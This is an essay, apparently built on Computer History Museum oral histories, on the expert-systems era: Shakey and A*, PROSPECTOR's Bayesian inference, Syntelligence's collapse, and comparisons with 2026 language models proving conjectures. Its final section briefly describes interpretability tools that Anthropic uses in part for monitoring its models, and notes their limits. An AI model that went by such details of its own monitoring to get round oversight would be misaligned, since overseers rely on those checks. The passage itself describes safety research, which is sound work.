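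The group also disagreed about whom AlphaGo had beaten. Paul Harmon said that a Chinese grandmaster had adopted the program's moves after playing it. Friedland said the grandmaster was Korean, and Feigenbaum recalled some argument over which of two players was the real champion. AlphaGo had beaten both players, Lee Sedol of South Korea in 2016 and Ke Jie of China in 2017, and Harmon may well have meant Ke.

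The commercial examples were about cars. Peter Norvig of Google had told Harmon that the company's self-driving car used neural networks to scan its surroundings and a knowledge-based system to decide where to turn. Norvig had admitted that the combination was technically rather a mess. Feigenbaum cited Mobileye, an Israeli maker of camera systems for cars that Intel had bought. He said its chief executive believed that safe driving required a rule-based system as well as cameras, and had 600 people writing rules, soon to be 1,000. Feigenbaum was quoting from memory, and a company that trains networks to see roads also needs many people to label images. The figure therefore needs checking before all 600 are counted as rule writers and treated as strong evidence for hybrid systems.

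Brown had a better argument from speech. He said at normal speed, "In mud eels are, in clay none are", which people seldom understand the first time but hear easily once they know the sentence. The sound alone doesn't contain enough information, so a listener has to predict what is coming. This shows that perception needs knowledge, but not that people have to write the knowledge down. Later in the session, Paul McJones, of the museum, said someone who worked on speech recognition had told him that it worked better the more linguists they fired in favour of machine learning.

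### The forecasts in 2026

Feigenbaum went further than the others, arguing that some problems, such as constructing a scientific theory or writing a novel, were purely symbolic. In his view, both required "deep thinking", a term he had invented to match deep learning, and nobody did either by recognising a good theory or novel. Grad wondered whether a program could learn from 100,000 ranked novels which manuscripts would sell, and Friedland replied that picking a good novel was a different task from writing one. In its catalogue, the Computer History Museum (2018) summarised this part of the discussion as being about AI's next leap, symbolic problem solving.

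By late 2026, trained models were writing proofs of famous conjectures, including VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no formula or program using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent.

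Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described both the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). According to him, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above zero. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), this bound eventually exceeds every power of n, but it is still far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method. Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the result and wrote the 70-page paper, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation.

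Feigenbaum was right that finding such a proof takes construction rather than recognition, since there was no proof to recognise. But he was wrong if he meant that only a program with rules written by people could construct one.

The evidence about scientific theories is less direct, and none of it concerns novels. Valiant had already stated what needed proving, whereas a scientist usually has to decide what needs explaining and then test the explanation against the world. Some of the AI proofs did contain new ideas. In October OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found that OpenAI's proof used a completely new kind of code, which she called "alien craziness" in a message quoted by Aaronson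 (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs do give the hybrid view some support, because both came with versions in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean is thoroughly symbolic. It applies fixed rules of logic to explicit statements and accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean proofs also usually draw on a large library of definitions and theorems written by hand, which is a knowledge base of a sort. Anthropic's version of VP ≠ VNP runs to about 73,000 lines. Its models' proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a few days earlier, took 17.4 million lines (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), too many for anyone to referee by reading.

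The pioneers had in mind hybrids in which the network handled perception and the rules handled reasoning, but here the network did the reasoning and the symbolic program checked it. Lean is also not always necessary, since only some of OpenAI's October results had a Lean version. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas and that they had verified and simplified the work themselves. Lean would deserve more of the credit if the models had used it to test and repair their attempts along the way, but Aaronson describes only its use to certify results at the end.

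Feigenbaum's forecast that AI would become a translator between people and complicated machines has proved more accurate. He had just bought a car with a 600-page manual, and wished he could simply tell the car, or PowerPoint, what he wanted. People now use language models in much this way. The models learned the skill from text, and Senator describes a language model as another way of capturing knowledge, taken from what people have written on the internet and not curated. Much of that writing consists of explanations, including doctors' explanations of their cases. This complicates Feigenbaum's gold comparison, because the models get some gold bars along with the dust.

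Senator wrote his comparison of the two booms in 2025, before these proofs. He thought that AI techniques usually end up as components of larger systems, as rules did inside databases, partly because a professional's job has many parts. A program that diagnoses well saves a doctor little time if diagnosis is a small part of the day. He saw three ways the language-model boom could end: in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in a gradual shift to realistic uses, which he hoped for and thought most likely; or in an "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. The proofs count in favour of an explosion, since few people expected them so soon. But mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that makes mistakes, because a proof checker such as Lean can catch them. Banks and hospitals have no equivalent checker for most of what a language model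 produces.

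## The Peter Hart interview

Peter Hart missed the last two sessions of the 2018 meeting, on the decline of the companies and on machine learning. He gave Brock his views on both subjects in about five hours of interviews, recorded on 16 May and 14 August 2018. Part 2, which covers expert systems, lasts almost three hours, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hart, Peter oral history part 2* (2018).

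Brock almost certainly recorded part 2 in Mountain View, although Brock and Petrozzi give the location as Fishers Island. During the session, Hart mentions having seen Lenat "here at the Computer History Museum" and uses "this museum" as an example of something to insure.

### Brock's questions

Brock came with notes. He introduced expert systems by saying that Hart, Richard Duda and Nils Nilsson had started combining rules with Bayesian statistics in about 1976, the year they published on it. When Hart said he had once run a laboratory in an old Fairchild building in Palo Alto, Brock supplied the street number and recognised it as Gordon Moore's former laboratory. Such preparation helps an interviewee remember, but it can also put the interviewer's facts into the record. Hart could not date the founding of Machine Intelligence Corporation, so Brock offered 1978 from his notes and Hart said,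 "Maybe '78."

He also asked for plain definitions. In the Computer History Museum's transcript of part 2, he asked what an explicit network is, how Hart would explain Bayesian inference to a reader of the interview, and what Chapter 7 bankruptcy means. Hart said he had never tried to explain Bayesian inference really simply.

Brock pressed Hart most on causes. After Hart described the bankruptcy of his company Syntelligence, Brock asked why he had closed it instead of reorganising it, and then why no investor had kept it alive until the recession passed. One had, but Hart had not mentioned it until then. Brock seldom challenged factual claims, although he should have questioned some of Hart's claims about PROSPECTOR.

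### What Shakey proved

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built between 1966 and 1972. It moved around a few rooms furnished with large painted blocks. Charles Rosen, who conceived the project, wanted a machine that would combine separate branches of AI, such as vision and planning. The proposal to ARPA, as DARPA was then called, described an "automaton" for reconnaissance. Hart calls the military mission "basically a cover story" in the Computer History Museum's transcript of part 1.

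The work produced A*, a method of finding the shortest route. For each place it reaches, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then continues from the place with the lowest total. The estimate can be the straight-line distance, which is never longer than the road, so the program cannot wrongly rule out the best route. Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael proved that A* always finds the shortest route, but several journals rejected their paper. Hart suspected that mathematicians had reviewed it and found finite networks trivial, but he told Brock that this was only conjecture.

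Asked what Shakey had contributed, Hart pointed to "the totality of the existence proof" rather than A* or any other single invention. Shakey had shown that a machine could perceive its surroundings, plan a solution nobody had programmed, carry it out and recover when something went wrong. Other researchers then knew that this was possible and could try to do it better.

Brock asked why SRI had not built a better Shakey. "Strictly government funding," Hart replied. The team had proposed an office assistant, and then a system to help technicians maintain fighter aircraft, but ARPA, which supplied perhaps 80 percent of the money, wanted neither. Hart wondered whether George Heilmeier was running the agency at the time, but Heilmeier did not take over until 1975.

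Hart had given the same cause a year earlier in *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, but there he also admitted that the robot had fallen short of the project's original aims. In the same article, Feigenbaum explained that DARPA had shifted its funding from robotics to speech understanding and knowledge-based systems, his own field. ARPA's withdrawal certainly ended the project. Determining whether the robot's shortcomings influenced the agency would require its own files, since both men were affected by the decision but did not make it.

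### PROSPECTOR and the misreading of MYCIN

With Shakey's funding about to end, Hart needed a new project. He had been going to small seminars at Stanford about MYCIN, the program for diagnosing infections, and wanted to try something similar in another field. He ruled out medicine because he thought doctors would be slow to accept computers, and oil because its exploration technology was already very advanced. Mining companies that looked for copper, molybdenum and other metals used computers much less. The US Geological Survey, whose western office shared a back fence with SRI, provided the first funding.

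Hart told Brock that he had misunderstood how MYCIN worked when he designed PROSPECTOR. MYCIN stored its rules separately. As it worked backward from one rule to another, it kept its place with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Hart thought that MYCIN's builders had joined the rules in a permanent network, so he built one for PROSPECTOR, in which each rule's conclusion led directly to the rules that used it.

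Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) confirm in *PROSPECTOR* that the program represented ore deposits as networks of inference rules. The interview is this report's only source for the mistake behind the design. The story is believable because it doesn't flatter Hart, although he added that he had probably ended up with a better structure than MYCIN's.

A programmer, Kurt Konolige, realised that the network had an unplanned advantage. The program could take all the data about a place at once, instead of asking a geologist one question at a time, and pass them forward through the network to a final score. The team divided a geological map into small squares and calculated a score for each, which produced a map of the most promising ground.

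Hart needed several attempts to get the geologists' knowledge. He began with Charles Park, a famous Stanford geologist, and got something like a checklist. "I didn't know enough to ask him the right questions," he said. A second model, made with the graduate student Alan Campbell, was better organised. The third expert, Marco Einaudi, worked out how to divide a model as geologists do, from the tectonic setting down to the minerals visible in the rock. After that, Hart said, new models became almost "cookie cutter". This supports Feigenbaum's view that a good knowledge engineer can get the knowledge, but Hart also needed an expert who could see how to organise it.

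### Prior and posterior odds

MYCIN attached certainty factors, numbers expressing confidence, to its conclusions. Hart considered them serviceable but ad hoc, and he and Duda replaced them with Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior probability, which is how likely something is before considering the evidence, and uses the evidence to update it to a posterior probability. Hart gave the example of hearing hoofbeats behind a hill, where a horse is a better guess than a unicorn.

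The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is where the hypothesis is true, divided by how common it is where the hypothesis is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from PROSPECTOR.

Suppose that 1% of sites contain a molybdenum deposit, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A certain mineral appears at 80% of sites with a deposit and at about 0.27% of sites without one, a ratio of about 300. If a geologist finds the mineral, the posterior odds are 1/99 × 300, or about 3 to 1, and the probability of a deposit is about 75%. If the geologist looks and the mineral is absent, the ratio is 20% divided by 99.7%, or about 0.2. The odds become 1/99 × 0.2, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

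A program can multiply the odds by another ratio for each new piece of evidence, but only if each piece adds independent information. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 20, would together raise a 1% probability to about 80%. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and the probability should be about 17%.

The numbers also came from experts' judgment, because there were too few well-studied sites to count. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) describes changes to Bayes' rule that were needed because experts' estimates usually contradict one another. In the example, the figures imply that about 1.1% of all sites have the mineral, but an expert might also estimate 5%. If a user cannot tell whether the mineral is present and gives the expert's figure of 5%, the probability of a deposit should stay at 1%,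 because the user has added no information. But a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the mineral (5% of 75% plus 95% of 0.2%) comes to almost 4%.

Duda and colleagues dealt with this by setting the answer to the prior when the user knows nothing new, and interpolating linearly from there to the results for definite presence and definite absence. A user who was 50% sure of the mineral would get about 36%. This is sensible, but it is a repair to probability theory. Hart told Brock that he and Duda had created "a very formal structure", but in 1976 they had claimed only some of the advantages of a formal method.

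### Did it find ore?

Hart's main evidence for PROSPECTOR was a test on the Mount Tolman molybdenum deposit. He said the team made a map from a company's early exploration data. According to Hart, the map matched the ore body later exposed by years of open-pit mining so closely that people might have suspected the team of faking it. It even showed a barren strip between two rich areas.

Hart got some of this wrong. He thought Mount Tolman was in Idaho, but it is in Washington State, and no company has ever opened a mine there, so the team must have compared its map with drilling results. That can still be a good test, and Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart published it in *Science* in 1982. Others have exaggerated the result in a different way. According to Terms from Artificial Intelligence's *PROSPECTOR*, the program helped discover a $100 million deposit in 1984, two years after the article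 appeared.

Hart was also "pretty certain" that the *Science* article had started the boom in expert systems. The publicity may have added to the boom, but it came too late to start it. By the time Hart left SRI in 1980, companies were already being founded and Schlumberger was interested in AI.

Two other publications give PROSPECTOR some support. Gaschnig (1980), in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, reported that its conclusions about uranium agreed very closely with those of the geologist who had designed the model. This shows that the team had captured the geologist's judgment, which could itself have been wrong. Hollister (1983), in *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, tested the program against actual ore. Given surface data from Island Copper in British Columbia, the program identified the part of the deposit with the best original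 ore, and it did the same for the other deposits tested. Hollister co-wrote the *Science* article, so this test was not independent.

These tests on deposits provide little evidence of how PROSPECTOR would do on barren ground. Hart said that miners examine about a thousand prospects for every one they can mine. A program that recognised the good one but also approved 5% of the others would recommend about 51 sites, 50 of them worthless. Narrowing a thousand sites to 51 would still save a lot of drilling, but a mining company would need to know that error rate before relying on the program.

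### Judea Pearl

Hart said that Judea Pearl, a friend at UCLA, had told him "in so many words" that he took up Bayesian reasoning because he saw how much further the PROSPECTOR work could go. Hart and Duda had only wanted their system to run. Pearl went on to develop Bayesian networks, which show how uncertain facts depend on one another and so help a program avoid counting the same evidence twice. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how this work helped turn AI towards probability in the late 1980s, though he mistakenly places Pearl at Berkeley.

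Pearl has given a different account of his idea's origin. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he credited a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, which convinced him that a reasoning program should consist of simple units passing messages to one another. He then settled on conditional probabilities as the messages in one direction and likelihood ratios in the other. His first paper on the method, in 1982, presented it as a generalisation of the likelihood-ratio rule that PROSPECTOR had used.

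The two accounts are compatible. PROSPECTOR could have shown Pearl that Bayesian updating worked in a network of rules, and Rumelhart could have suggested how to organise the calculation. Hart's account probably oversimplifies what influenced Pearl, and it relies on his memory of a private conversation.

### Schlumberger and Syntelligence

Schlumberger, the oilfield company, hired Hart to set up an AI laboratory after its chairman, Jean Riboud, declared AI "the new oil". Hart called it the first in a commercial corporation, but that depends on whether one counts Bolt Beranek and Newman, a private research firm that had an AI department in the 1960s. Schlumberger gave Hart two or three years to produce something anybody in the company would care about. He admired the arrangement but left after about two and a half years, and did not tell Brock what the laboratory had produced.

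He and Duda then helped found Syntelligence, which began work in 1983. Hart did not want to sell shells. He and a co-founder, Steve Weyl, spent months looking for a kind of financial work in which experience mattered. Traders and fund managers all had convincing stories about their methods, but Hart concluded that this didn't prove expertise, because those without a good story didn't last. Car insurance was also unsuitable, because insurers could already set prices from statistics. The founders chose assessing loans and insurance for medium-sized businesses, where lenders and insurers relied on the judgment of experienced staff.

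They expected to reuse PROSPECTOR and found it useless for the purpose. Duda, René Reboh and Tore Risch created a new language, Syntel, that worked with tables and probabilities. Given ranges of likely revenues and costs, for example, Syntel could calculate the range of likely profits. Hart said Syntel was rule-based only "by courtesy", and Syntelligence had succeeded partly by abandoning the rule-based technique for which he was known.

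By the late 1980s, he said, the company was profitable and had customers in four countries. A Canadian bank had used the system to assess $10 billion to $15 billion in possible transactions. At the Christmas party in 1989, the managers told themselves they had enough cash to last a year without a sale. Then the recession came, banks and insurers stopped buying, and the company sold nothing for a year. Hart took it into bankruptcy in 1991. He insisted that the AI winter had "nothing to do with" the failure.

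Hart remembered the recession as the worst between the war and 2008, but those of the 1970s and early 1980s were deeper. Still, this one hit banks hard, and each sale of the system took six months to a year and needed approval from the top of the customer's company. The recession therefore explains the lost sales well, but it is less clear why investors who had already put in nearly $25 million would not fund another year. Haigh wrote that by then nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups, so the AI winter may have affected Syntelligence's investors even if it did not affect its customers.

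The exception was Sun Alliance, a British insurer that was both an investor and the largest customer. It bought the assets, kept the core technical team and ran the business for a while, probably to support its own system. Hart was no longer involved and didn't know where the software or the staff had gone.

The fate of the knowledge is harder to trace, because it had never belonged entirely to Syntelligence. Customers such as American International Group supplied the underwriting expertise, and Syntelligence put it into a form its software could run. A lawyer, Mike Stern, wrote licences that settled who owned what, but Hart had forgotten the terms. If copies of the licences survive, they could show whether the customers kept their knowledge bases and whether they could have used them without Syntel.

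Hart's next expert system lasted longer. At the office-machine maker Ricoh, he and Jamey Graham built one for help-desk staff dealing with faulty copiers. It calculated which question would narrow down the fault most and opened the manual at the relevant page. Hart said Ricoh used it for about ten years.

### Every weight and no theory

Hart found the progress of deep learning astonishing and ironic. In the Shakey years, he and Nilsson had studied the brain in the hope that its wiring would tell them how to build a vision program. Biologists later mapped the whole nervous system of a tiny worm. Engineers know even more about a trained neural network, including every connection, the strength or "weight" of each one, and how the network was trained. Yet Hart said there was "not much of a theory" of how these networks work or why they work so well.

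He suspected the difficulty came from the way people make these networks. Engineers normally divide a complicated system into parts they can understand and test separately. Einaudi had divided PROSPECTOR's models this way, so a geologist who doubted a score could look for the rule responsible. Training produces no such divisions, or at least none that anybody chose. Hart called himself an "armchair philosopher" on the subject and admitted he was exaggerating a little, because researchers could already identify what some parts of a vision network responded to.

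Researchers have since learned to read much more of what happens inside a network, but they are still far from a full explanation. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The interpretability team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It had made better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already based some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

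Hart was in effect asking both what a network computes and why training produces one that works so well. Anthropic's tools help with the first question. A researcher with a readable description of everything a model does might still not know why training made it so capable. PROSPECTOR's builders never faced the second question because they had put in the rules themselves.
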